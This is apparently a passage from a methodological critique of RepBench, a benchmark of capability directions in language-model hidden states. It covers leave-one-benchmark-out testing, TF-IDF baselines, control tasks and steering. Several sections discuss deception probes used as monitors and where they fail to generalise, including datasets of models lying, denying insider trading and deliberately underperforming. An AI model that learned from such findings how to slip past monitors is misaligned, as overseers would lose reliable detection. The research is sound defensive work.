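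Part of the contrast comes from comparing about 46,000 text vectors with 94 pooled vectors. When every pooled vector has its own cluster, the silhouette is 0 by convention, so the curve must fall by the time it reaches 94 clusters. With 46,000 texts, 94 clusters still contain about 490 texts each on average, and further splitting can separate one benchmark or template from another. We would therefore expect the pooled curve to peak somewhere, but not necessarily at 4 to 15 clusters.

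Li and colleagues included random grouping as a control for retrieval in the second version, but not for the silhouette, so randomly grouped texts might have the same peak. Shuffling individual texts would be a weak control, because the averages of large random groups are all close to the corpus mean, which standardization has set to zero, and scaling them to length 1 mostly magnifies noise. Shuffling whole benchmarks among the targets, while keeping the number per target the same, would be more informative. If the peak stayed at 4 to 15, it would reflect the averaging of benchmarks, regardless of their labels.

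To compare the clusters with the human taxonomy, Li and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The ordinary Rand index, RI, is the share of all pairs of targets that two groupings treat alike, either by putting both targets together in each grouping or by separating them in each. The adjusted index corrects for chance:

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\text{RI}-E[\text{RI}]}{1-E[\text{RI}]},$$

where $E[\text{RI}]$ is the value expected from random groupings with clusters of the same sizes. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. In the first version, the scores are between 0.05 and 0.13.

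This low agreement is hard to interpret. The 94 targets belong to only 11 of the 13 families, and four clusters couldn't score 1 even if each were an exact union of families. The families are also loosely defined, so the models' groupings could be reasonable and still disagree with them. The groupings could also follow surface patterns. Multilingual, coding and mathematical targets often separate, while reasoning, factuality, social and safety targets mix. The targets that separate have the most distinctive-looking texts, with foreign words, program syntax or formulas, but they also differ in the abilities they require.

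### Truthfulness probes trained on many datasets

Researchers had already pooled datasets to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets, using 41 for training and the other eight, which came from three other kinds of task, for testing. They mostly used Llama-2-7B-chat.

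A logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, reached 82.3% accuracy on that dataset and 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. When trained on all the training datasets, it reached 69.2% on those eight, and DiffMean reached 70.5%. Asking the model whether the answers were correct gave 64.8%.

More training tasks generally raised the accuracy, but using 800 texts per dataset instead of 10 made little difference. The formula above suggests that this is because extra texts improve the estimate of a benchmark's mean, including its style $e_b$, while extra benchmarks reduce the influence of $e_b$.

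These probes also have an advantage that RepBench's lack. Each dataset contains both correct and incorrect texts, so its general style appears on both sides. If $s_b^{+}$ and $s_b^{-}$ are the styles of its correct and incorrect texts, the difference between their means is

$$(t+e_b+s_b^{+})-(e_b+s_b^{-})=t+(s_b^{+}-s_b^{-}).$$

The dataset's own style cancels before any pooling. In RepBench, the positives and negatives come from different datasets, and $e_b$ remains.

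Pooling may not remove a style difference between correct and incorrect texts if many of the datasets share it. For most of the text-generation datasets, Liu and colleagues took the correct answers from the original datasets but had GPT-4-turbo write the false ones, so a probe could partly be detecting GPT-4-turbo's writing. That wouldn't work on the multiple-choice datasets, where the wrong answers were part of the original questions.

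#### Whether the direction is shared

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) later reached a more negative conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They fitted probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets of general questions, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred well between similar tasks, such as the factual question sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but much worse between most other pairs of tasks. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

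A cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 is far from zero here, because two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of the main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. In the worked example, two benchmarks that share a real target have a cosine of only 0.33, so low cosines alone don't rule out a common component.

The same study's transfer tests are better evidence than the cosines. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. The best combination they found of the six separate probe directions, using labels from the seventh dataset, also did worse than that probe. So what the tasks share could not replace training on the task itself. The study uses far fewer datasets than Liu and colleagues did, and its labels describe the model's own answers instead of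 answers supplied to it. These differences may also explain part of the disagreement.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific directions coexist. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. They failed on sycophantic lying (AUC about 0.55), in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the domains did well on each.

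Such a probe doesn't need a common component. Suppose each of $k$ domains has its own direction $d_i$, all perpendicular, and take their sum:

$$w=d_1+d_2+\dots+d_k,\qquad w\cdot d_i=\lVert d_i\rVert^2>0 .$$

The sum of the domain-specific directions points the right way in every domain, even though the domains have nothing in common, as long as the other directions add little noise. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes did about as well as training one probe on all the data, and Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction could be a combination of specific ones. Good results on the pooled benchmarks are therefore weak evidence for a common capability direction, which has to be tested on a benchmark outside the pool.

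The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence, because each probe was trained on one kind and tested on another. However, Gemini-3-Pro wrote both the true and false statements for four of the five kinds. The two sides therefore don't differ in authorship, but the way Gemini makes a statement false could still be a $g$.

Ying and colleagues also offer a better measure of whether two probes agree. It weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

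$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data. Two probes can differ greatly in dimensions that hardly vary and still give nearly the same scores. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It would be a useful addition to comparisons of capability directions, which face the same problem.

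#### Choosing data and layers

The variety of the texts can matter more than the number of datasets. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones, such as that Paris is not in Australia. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUC on the negated statements was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes that tracked whether the city and country belong together would be expected to produce this result. Pooling many datasets of affirmative statements would leave this pattern in $g$, but adding negated statements would expose it.

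Directions for the truth of arithmetic statements appeared at later layers than those for simple facts, though from the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked on both. A researcher who pools factual and arithmetic benchmarks at an early layer may therefore combine statements whose truth the model has already computed with statements whose truth it has not.

A probe trained on other data can outperform one trained on the benchmark itself. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared two probes for MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on simple factual statements and the other on 70% of the MMLU data. The probe trained on simple statements generally had the higher AUC on MMLU questions, perhaps because a clean contrast helped more than a matching format.

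A second dataset can also be used, without averaging, to choose which principal components a probe uses. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on three other deception datasets. On one about reporting insider trading, the ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.706. They then searched the 100 leading principal components of the training data for those that helped on the new dataset, and fitted the probe using only these. With about 15 components, the probe reached an AUC of 0.929.

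The role-playing texts thus already contained the useful information, but the ordinary probe gave more weight to components that didn't transfer. The search used labels from the new dataset, so 0.929 is an upper bound on what such a selection might achieve. When a language model chose the components from their descriptions, without seeing the new dataset, the AUC was 0.881. On a dataset about deliberate underperformance, the same method raised the AUC only from 0.606 to 0.662.

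## Testing on unseen benchmarks and against word counts

A pooled direction can score well on the benchmarks it was fitted on even if those benchmarks have nothing in common. RepBench therefore uses leave-one-benchmark-out testing (LOBO), which fits a probe on all but one of a target's benchmarks and tests it on the one left out. A high score means the probe responds to something the benchmarks share, which could still be a topic or vocabulary. The second version of RepBench also compares hidden states with plain word counts, and the counts do almost as well.

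### A target with three benchmarks

Suppose a target has three benchmarks, A, B and C, with 150 texts each. Li and colleagues would collect about 2,700 negatives, split them evenly between fitting and testing, and fit three probes. The AUCs in this table are invented.

| Fold | Positives for fitting | Positives for testing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | C | 0.95 |
| 2 | A and C | B | 0.80 |
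| 3 | B and C | A | 0.45 |

Each AUC covers 150 × 1,350 = 202,500 pairs of a positive and a negative text. The target's score is the median of the three AUCs, 0.80, which doesn't show that the probe does worse than guessing on A. The mean would be 0.73. With only two benchmarks, the median and the mean are the same.

When Li and colleagues instead split a target's texts at random, the AUC is close to 1.0 for almost every target. They attribute this to dataset fingerprints and treat such scores as an upper bound. The earlier model of pooling shows how fingerprints produce this result. A text from benchmark $b$ contains the target's contribution $t$, the shared style $g$ and the benchmark's own style $e_b$. If these are perpendicular and the average negative is zero, the expected DiffMean score of a positive test text is

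$$\text{random split: }\lVert t\rVert^2+\lVert g\rVert^2+\frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{m},\qquad \text{LOBO: }\lVert t\rVert^2+\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

With three benchmarks and the squared lengths used before (1, 1 and 4), the text scores 3.33 after a random split and 2 under LOBO. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, $t$ and $g$ would be zero and the scores would be 1.33 and 0. A random split can therefore give an excellent AUC for a label that covers three unrelated datasets, while LOBO should give about 0.5.

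LOBO loses this advantage when benchmarks share material. Formal mathematical reasoning has a mean DiffMean AUC of 0.98 in the first version, and its sources include both MATH and MATH500. When MATH500 is left out, MATH stays in the training data, so this fold works much like a random split. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news corpus, describes duplicates across training and test data as a recognised form of leakage. It also cites an argument for source-aware splits, which keep everything from one source on the same side, and LOBO does this only if the benchmarks are separate sources.

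### Scores across models and targets

In the second version, Li and colleagues ran LOBO on twelve open models and 94 targets, which gives 1,128 combinations for each readout. The mean AUC is 0.814 for DiffMean, 0.808 for logistic regression, 0.764 for the best principal component and 0.662 for J-Lens. Logistic regression still wins more individual combinations than any other readout, which can happen if it wins by small margins and loses by larger ones. DiffMean also had the highest mean in the first version, but logistic regression won 38% of the combinations, compared with 30% for DiffMean, 17% for the best principal component and 15% for J-Lens.

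The gap of 0.006 between the two leading readouts is too small to choose between them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, suggest that a difference of only about half a percentage point between two probe set-ups may not be real, and recommend repeating the comparison on subsamples to check. DiffMean had the highest mean on ten of the twelve models in the first version, but this is weaker confirmation than ten independent results would be. All twelve models were given the same texts, so a quirk of the texts could give DiffMean the same small lead on each model.

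AUC varies much more across targets than across readouts. In the second version, mean AUCs range from 0.49 for graph structural reasoning, which is no better than guessing, to 1.00. In the first version, "argumentative reasoning and persuasion" scores 0.26, well below 0.5, which means the negatives usually score higher than the held-out positives. This can happen when a target's two benchmarks differ from the average negative in opposite ways. For example, one might contain long essays and the other single sentences, with most negatives in between.

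For each model, Li and colleagues report each readout at the depth where it did best on the test data. They call this choice descriptive because it makes the scores somewhat too high. The effect is probably small for DiffMean. Its mean AUC on Qwen3-8B in the first version is 0.774, 0.774, 0.783 and 0.785 at the four depths, so the best is only 0.006 above the average. DiffMean also beats logistic regression at every depth on the two models for which they report all four depths. J-Lens varies much more, from 0.524 to 0.675 on Qwen3-8B, so its reported score depends heavily on the choice of depth.

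### How far a topic can go

The negatives come from unrelated tasks, so a probe may need only the topic to recognise the positives. For example, "clinical evidence grounding and safety" has three benchmarks and 450 texts in the first version. Imagine a detector that gives every medical text one score and every other text a lower one. It can't tell whether a medical question requires clinical evidence. Suppose also that ten medical datasets filed under other targets each supply 30 negatives, which is probably generous. Then 300 of the 2,700 negatives, or 11%, tie with the positives, and the AUC is

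$$0.889+\frac{0.111}{2}\approx 0.94 .$$

The target's actual AUC in the first version is 0.95. The similarity doesn't establish that the probe detects medicine, but detecting medicine would be almost enough to get this score.

Li and colleagues' comparison with other research also suggests that their negatives are easy. In the first version, "uncertainty metacognition" has an AUC of 0.89. They cite a study of uncertainty in Llama-3.1-8B, where Ji and colleagues got AUCs of only 0.67 to 0.74 from hidden states. "Code semantic verification and equivalence" scores 0.96, while the study cited for comparison reached 0.79 on telling equivalent from non-equivalent pairs of programs, or 0.65 after adversarial edits. Li and colleagues treat these results as converging evidence, though they warn that the protocols differ. But it would be strange for a general benchmark to measure uncertainty better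 than a study devoted to it. More likely, Ji and colleagues had to separate similar texts, while RepBench's probe only has to separate problems like the one about Theo's change from unrelated material.

Li and colleagues seem to have split the negatives by text, so both halves contain texts from the same datasets. This may also raise the probe's AUC. A logistic regression can learn to give low scores to the layouts of those datasets, and a left-out positive benchmark avoids this penalty just because its layout is new. To measure this effect, a researcher could test the probe on unrelated benchmarks that are also missing from the training negatives. Their AUC should average 0.5, and anything higher would be due to their unfamiliarity.

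In the first version, 39 targets have only two benchmarks, so each fold fits the probe on just one, with no second benchmark to dilute that benchmark's style in the direction. The scores for these targets may underestimate how well a direction fitted on both benchmarks would perform, and they can't show that pooling helped.

The choice of unseen benchmark matters too. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that datasets differ widely in how well they expose shortcuts in question-answering models, partly because different datasets can contain the same shortcuts. TriviaQA exposed them best, but a model trained on it relied on shortcuts almost five times as much as models trained on SQuAD or Natural Questions. A benchmark that makes a demanding test may therefore be a poor source of training texts, and LOBO uses every benchmark for both purposes.

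### Hidden states against word counts

The most informative control in RepBench's second version replaces hidden states with TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. This is an old method for representing a text by its words, with no language model involved. It gives each text one number for every word, and here also for every pair of neighbouring words. In its basic form, the number for term $w$ in text $x$ is

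$$\text{tf}(w,x)\,\ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)},$$

where $\text{tf}(w,x)$ is how often the term occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts in the corpus and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number of texts that contain the term. The second version has 44,387 texts. A word found in half of them counts 0.69 per occurrence, and a word found in only 44 counts 6.92. Common words therefore matter little. TF-IDF contains nothing about word order beyond neighbouring pairs, and it treats synonyms as unrelated words.

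Li and colleagues compared the two in a retrieval test like the earlier one, but over all 94 targets. They reported top-1 retrieval and a pairwise AUC, which is the chance that two vectors for the same target are more similar than two for different targets.

| Second version | Top-1 | Pairwise AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.120 | 0.755 |
| TF-IDF words and word pairs | 0.101 | 0.736 |
| Random grouping | 0.010 | 0.500 |

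Grouping texts at random gives chance results, so averaging vectors doesn't by itself make them recognisable. This control can't separate capability from style, because randomly grouped texts share neither.

The TF-IDF result is more of a problem. Guessing among 94 targets succeeds in 1/94 of cases, so word counts achieve

$$\frac{0.101-1/94}{0.120-1/94}\approx 0.83$$

of the hidden states' gain over chance. For pairwise AUC the share is 93%. In absolute terms, hidden states find the right match for about 11 of the 94 targets and word counts for between 9 and 10.

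#### What the similar scores mean

Similar totals don't prove that the hidden-state vectors work because of these words, since the two methods could succeed on different targets. If their successes were independent, both would be right on about 1.2% of targets (0.120 × 0.101). If the hidden states succeeded wherever the word counts did, both would be right on 10.1%. The totals are compatible with either possibility. Researchers could distinguish them by comparing the methods target by target, or by checking whether hidden states still help a classifier that has the word counts.

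A text's demands can also come from its words. For example, "how many" and "at the same rate" help make the painting problem mathematical. Even a perfect representation of this demand would be derived from the same words that TF-IDF counts, so some agreement between the model's hidden states and TF-IDF is expected even if the hidden states represent far more.

Still, the result limits what the retrieval test can show, because the claim that hidden states carry more information about these targets than vocabulary does rests on a difference of 0.019 in both measures. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* argues that a benchmark needs scrutiny when experiments that take little compute and ignore most of the content score well on it, which is similar to what happened here. Even the small lead may not come from capabilities. TF-IDF doesn't directly measure layout, and it can't match two texts in different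 languages unless they share words. Hidden states can encode that both texts are in a foreign language, which helps to find a multilingual target.

However, retrieval may underestimate hidden states because it compares whole vectors, including parts unrelated to the target, whereas a fitted probe can give those parts little weight. LOBO would be the fairer comparison, but Li and colleagues report no word-count baseline for the LOBO grid, so their results don't show how much of the mean AUC of 0.814 vocabulary could explain. The TF-IDF score of 0.736 can't serve as that baseline because it measures the similarity of pooled vectors.

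The missing baseline would take little compute to run. A researcher would replace the hidden states with TF-IDF vectors, fit a logistic regression on the same folds and compare the two scores for each target. If the word-count classifier scored 0.80, the high LOBO average would be little evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. If it scored 0.65, the targets with the largest gaps between the two scores would be the best places to look for capabilities.

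### A shared instruction

One control under LOBO changes the wording of prompts, but only for summarization. Li and colleagues paraphrased the closing instruction that three benchmarks shared, and every AUC stayed at 0.9947 or higher, so the probes don't need that exact sentence. They kept the source documents, negatives, folds and layers fixed, so the probes could still be responding to the documents' style or length, or to any request for a summary.

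A researcher could separate the request from the documents by keeping the same documents and asking for a translation of half of them instead of a summary. A probe that only detects the documents would then do no better than guessing. But a probe could still succeed by recognising requests for a summary, whether or not the model can write one.

### Tests that go further

Several other tests can remove explanations that LOBO leaves open.

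| Test | Explanation it can exclude | Explanation that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The probe is flexible enough to learn any labelling | Surface patterns that go with the real label |
| Matched hard negatives | Topic or setting | Traces of how researchers made or chose the matches |
| Format crossed with content | The format in question | Other signs of where a text came from |
| Outcome labels within a benchmark | The benchmark's general style | Difficulty, length and lucky guesses |
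| Nested choice of layer | A score raised by picking the best layer afterwards | Any surface pattern |

#### Random labels

Control tasks address a different worry, that a flexible probe might learn a task on its own rather than read the answer from hidden states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, an earlier language model, with probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could only memorise the labels. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

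A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The control can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave the linear probe slightly higher accuracy than the second, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4 points. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) later presented software they built to generate such controls automatically, and they advise distrusting a probe's accuracy when its selectivity is low.

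*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the method because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one label in the control, so the control rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the hidden states came from a random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

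For capability directions, a more serious limit is that random labels break every connection with the text, including the confounds. High selectivity therefore doesn't rule out a confound, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes it to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. If all of a target's positives were file names, a probe would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it only detected file names.

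A version better suited to RepBench would give a random label to each benchmark instead of each word, and test the probe on new texts from the same benchmarks. If the probe again scored close to 1.0, that would show that a probe can reach the random-split scores just by recognising benchmarks.

#### Hard negatives and crossed designs

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed that a probe trained without a single example of a concept can still detect it better than chance. They worked with ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For each object, such as a horse, they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 pictures without the object that the probe wrongly accepted. They then trained a second probe with these false positives as its positive examples. On real test images, the second probes had an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for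 the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which is higher than the 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets.

The ordinary probes thus rely heavily on things that accompany an object. Some of the overlap may be legitimate, since an animal with four legs and a mane shares real features with a horse. The procedure is easy to apply to text. For each RepBench target, a researcher could read the highest-scoring negatives, remove any that do require the capability, and test the probe on the rest. Wang and colleagues made hard negatives by rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones, and their probes failed on most of them.

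Testing a probe on a new topic does not rule out that it learned a surface pattern. In *Rift* (2026), a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained to separate lies from honest answers about geography, history or science. Whichever subject it was trained on, it separated them perfectly on the other two. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template that set up the lies, which was the same for all three subjects. RepBench has the opposite problem when its benchmarks differ in layout but share a topic. A crossed design such as Devbunova's 2×2 experiment varies the two independently.

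#### Outcome labels and nested choices

Outcome labels let positives and negatives come from the same benchmark, but other patterns can still predict the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish two classes of hidden states, recovering and failed. Success was more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among the states at each position, which preserved each position's success rate but randomised which questions were labelled as successes.

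The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain the probes' advantage. Question difficulty still could, because the model may succeed more often on an easy question than on a hard one at the same position.

RepBench can't use an equivalent control with its current labels, because all the texts from a source benchmark are positive for a given target, and shuffling identical labels changes nothing. If Li and colleagues added outcome labels, they could shuffle the success and failure labels within each benchmark and see how much of the AUC remained.

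The choice of layer needs a separate remedy, a nested design. A researcher sets aside one benchmark, chooses the layer using only the others, and then tests once on the benchmark set aside. With three benchmarks, the remaining two can take turns as training and validation data, but with two, only one remains, and the layer would have to be chosen using other targets. Yoo and Skapars used a related procedure to choose principal components, searching on four fifths of a new dataset and testing on the last fifth. This keeps the test examples out of the search, but both parts come from the same dataset, so a component that detects that dataset's fingerprint would pass.

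### Deception probes on new data

Such tests matter in practice for deception probes because a monitor has to work in situations missing from its training data. The role-playing probe that Yoo and Skapars tested did poorly on reports of insider trading and on deliberate underperformance, but it reached an AUC of 0.874 on a third dataset, in which a model denies insider trading when asked to confirm it. Probes trained on each new dataset reached AUCs between 0.869 and 0.950, using only the 100 leading components of the role-playing data. Likewise, a RepBench target with a low LOBO score may still have a usable signal in the hidden states that the probe missed.

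Yoo and Skapars used the probes' weights to look for useful components. The components that the original probe relied on most transferred about as badly as the full probe. The components that a probe for the new data relied on most did no better on deliberate underperformance, where the resulting probe scored below chance. A component can separate the classes in both datasets but with opposite signs, so a probe that learned the sign from one dataset will be wrong on the other. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) restricted its probes to directions along which a model's personas differ, and these probes generalised better across datasets than probes on the full hidden states.

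More varied training data can help as well. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters under eight changes of style. With standard training data, the probes were fragile, and seemed more so on larger models. After Kumar added varied styles to the training data, the mean AUC on unseen styles was between 0.979 and 0.983 on both the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models. Kumar concludes that the narrow training data had caused the apparent effect of model size. The result supports RepBench's policy of collecting several sources for each target, though benchmarks differ in much more than style.

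Another difference between training and use is who wrote the text. Training data are off-policy when something other than the model under study generated them, such as a person or another model. In 2026, Skapars and colleagues examined how such data affect how well probes generalise. Li and colleagues cite the AUCs of more than 0.90 that Skapars and colleagues reported for separating sycophantic from other responses, and specify that these come from matched conditions. Those conditions are easier than the ones a monitor faces when it is trained on responses from elsewhere and has to work on what the model writes itself.

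The difference between reading a text and writing it matters little for most of RepBench's texts, because they are prompts, which a model always reads. It matters for records that contain finished work, such as the code changes from SWE-bench Verified. A hidden state at the end of someone else's code change reflects how the model reads a solution, and its hidden states while writing one could be quite different.

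## What steering experiments add

A high probe score shows that hidden states predict a label, but the model's later layers may ignore the information that the probe uses. Steering tests this by changing the hidden states and observing the output. Researchers either add a direction $v$ with some strength $\alpha$ or remove it, a step called ablation:

$$\text{addition: } h'=h+\alpha v,\qquad \text{ablation: } h'=h-(\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v ,$$

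where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. If the output changes, the later layers respond to something in that direction, which no AUC can show.

However, the model may not use that direction without steering. If $v$ is the DiffMean vector, adding it with a strength of 1 moves the average hidden state of the negative texts to that of the positive texts. Much larger strengths produce hidden states unlike those of any ordinary text, and almost any large enough push will change the output. Comparing the effect with that of a random vector of the same length helps to rule out the size of the push as the only cause.

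Even a moderate push can steer the model successfully with a direction that mostly reflects a surface pattern. In the earlier worked case, the capability adds (1, 0) to the hidden state, the surface pattern adds (0, 3), and DiffMean gives (1, 3), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with the capability. Suppose the later layers use only the first number. Adding (1, 3) to a text with neither property raises that number from 0 to 1, just as the capability would, even though (1, 3) is almost parallel to the surface pattern. Comparing the result with a random direction wouldn't expose the problem, because a random direction would rarely overlap with the capability this much.

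### Replacing purpose-made pairs with benchmark records

In RepBench's second version, Li and colleagues repeated two published experiments with benchmark data instead of the original texts. One used the method of Panickssery and colleagues to steer hallucination, the tendency to give false answers. The original direction came from 1,000 contrast pairs. Li and colleagues replaced these with 1,000 records from HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, and kept everything else the same.

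They computed both directions at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat and scaled them to equal length, so that adding either one would change the activations by the same amount. They then added each direction with strengths of −1 and +1 while the model answered all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which neither set of training texts includes. They measured the average probability that the model gave to the incorrect option. Without steering, it was 0.4602, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options.

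As the steering strength goes from −1 to +1, this probability rises by 0.1343 with the original direction and by 0.1050 with the HaluEval direction, which is 78.2% as much. Li and colleagues also note that the HaluEval direction's effect has the same sign as the original's and rises steadily with strength. This is weak evidence, because at small strengths the change in probability is roughly proportional to strength. Nearly any direction would therefore give a steady rise or a steady fall, and about half would give a rise. The size of the effect is more informative, since a random direction would probably do much less, but Li and colleagues don't report a random direction's effect for comparison.

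They also give no error estimates, so it is unclear whether the original pairs are really better. The gap between the two effects is 0.0293. If its standard deviation across questions were 0.3, the standard error over 817 questions would be about 0.010, and the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.017, and the gap could well be noise. A different sample of 1,000 HaluEval records would also give a slightly different direction, which adds uncertainty.

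The result shows that ordinary benchmark records can yield a direction that works on a different benchmark, so the direction can't consist only of patterns specific to HaluEval. It could still contain a pattern that the two benchmarks share. For example, if false answers in both tend to sound more confident than true ones, a direction for confident wording would have the same effect.

The test provides little evidence about the rest of RepBench's method. It used a single source, HaluEval, so it did not test pooling across sources. Li and colleagues also used contrast pairs in both conditions, whereas the negatives for RepBench's targets normally come from a broad set of unrelated texts. A direction built with those negatives might do worse.

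### A readout test near its ceiling

Part of the other repeated experiment, on refusal, measures how well each direction separates harmful from harmless requests. Li and colleagues computed both directions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They tested the directions on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and 159 from HarmBench, comparing each harmful set with the same 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca.

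| AUC in the second version, by test prompts | Original data | RepBench data |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 1.0000 | 0.9996 |
| HarmBench | 0.9987 | 0.9988 |

These differences amount to a few pairs of prompts. JailbreakBench gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, so an AUC of 0.9996 means the direction ranks about four pairs wrongly. A single harmless prompt that scores higher than four harmful ones would be enough to produce that result. HarmBench gives 15,900 pairs, so the difference of 0.0001 is one or two pairs. Li and colleagues rightly decline to call that difference a win for RepBench.

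When every score is this close to 1, the test can't rank the datasets or show that they are equally good, because a better direction has almost no room to score higher. Wang and colleagues found that simple classifiers based on word sequences also separate such prompts almost perfectly, so directions that track very different things could all score close to 1. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would make a more useful test. In the steering part of the experiment, the RepBench direction also changed the model's behaviour.

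Li and colleagues steer behaviours in both experiments and do not measure how steering affects any of the catalogue's skills, such as mathematical reasoning. A model that answers falsely or refuses is selecting among outputs it can already produce, whereas it has to carry out a calculation to solve the painting problem. If the direction for mathematics tracks topic or task type, steering along it could make answers more mathematical without making them more correct, so a test of the skill has to count correct answers.

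### Steering between reasoning and memory

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built their direction from benchmark items to separate questions that need reasoning from questions that mainly need a remembered fact. They also counted correct answers.

Hong and colleagues used GSM8K and its multilingual version, MGSM, for the reasoning side. They used PopQA, which asks for facts, and the humanities questions from C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, for the memory side. They divided a fifth benchmark, MMLU-Pro, between the two sides. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and those above 0.5 went to the reasoning side. The researchers checked a sample of these scores against human ratings and found a strong correlation.

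The direction is the DiffMean between the two sides at the last token of the question. On MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between questions' scores along this direction and GPT-4o's scores is 0.840 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. The programming exercises in MBPP and HumanEval fall near the boundary between the two sides. Hong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that programming needs both reasoning and memory.

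They then added the direction to the hidden states of all question tokens at one layer, with a positive strength for the reasoning datasets and a negative one for the memory datasets. They tuned the size of the strength on validation questions. The table gives the accuracy gains, in percentage points, for the four base models.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM |
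|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 7.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The largest gain is for Gemma2-9B, whose accuracy rises from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro. Many of the other gains are about one percentage point, or ten questions in a thousand, and could be due to chance. The absence of losses is weak evidence that steering helps, because the tuning can always select a strength close to zero, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Tuning a random direction in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from the tuning alone.

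These results are closer to success than anything in RepBench, but the direction is not a general measure of ability. Hong and colleagues had to know the type of question to choose the sign. They also took the direction from the same benchmarks they used to measure the gains, so the experiment has no equivalent of LOBO.

#### New versions of old problems

Hong and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic to test whether the direction affects reasoning or the recall of familiar problems. The benchmark consists of 100 templates made from GSM8K problems, each filled in with 50 different sets of details, such as new numbers. Positive strengths raised accuracy on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic in all four models. Negative strengths lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a strength of −0.05 slightly improved it. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K during training and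 could answer partly from memory.

That explanation fits, but GSM-Symbolic's problems may also just be harder for these models, in which case any disturbance of the hidden states could reduce accuracy more there. Steering along an unrelated direction would help to tell the two explanations apart.

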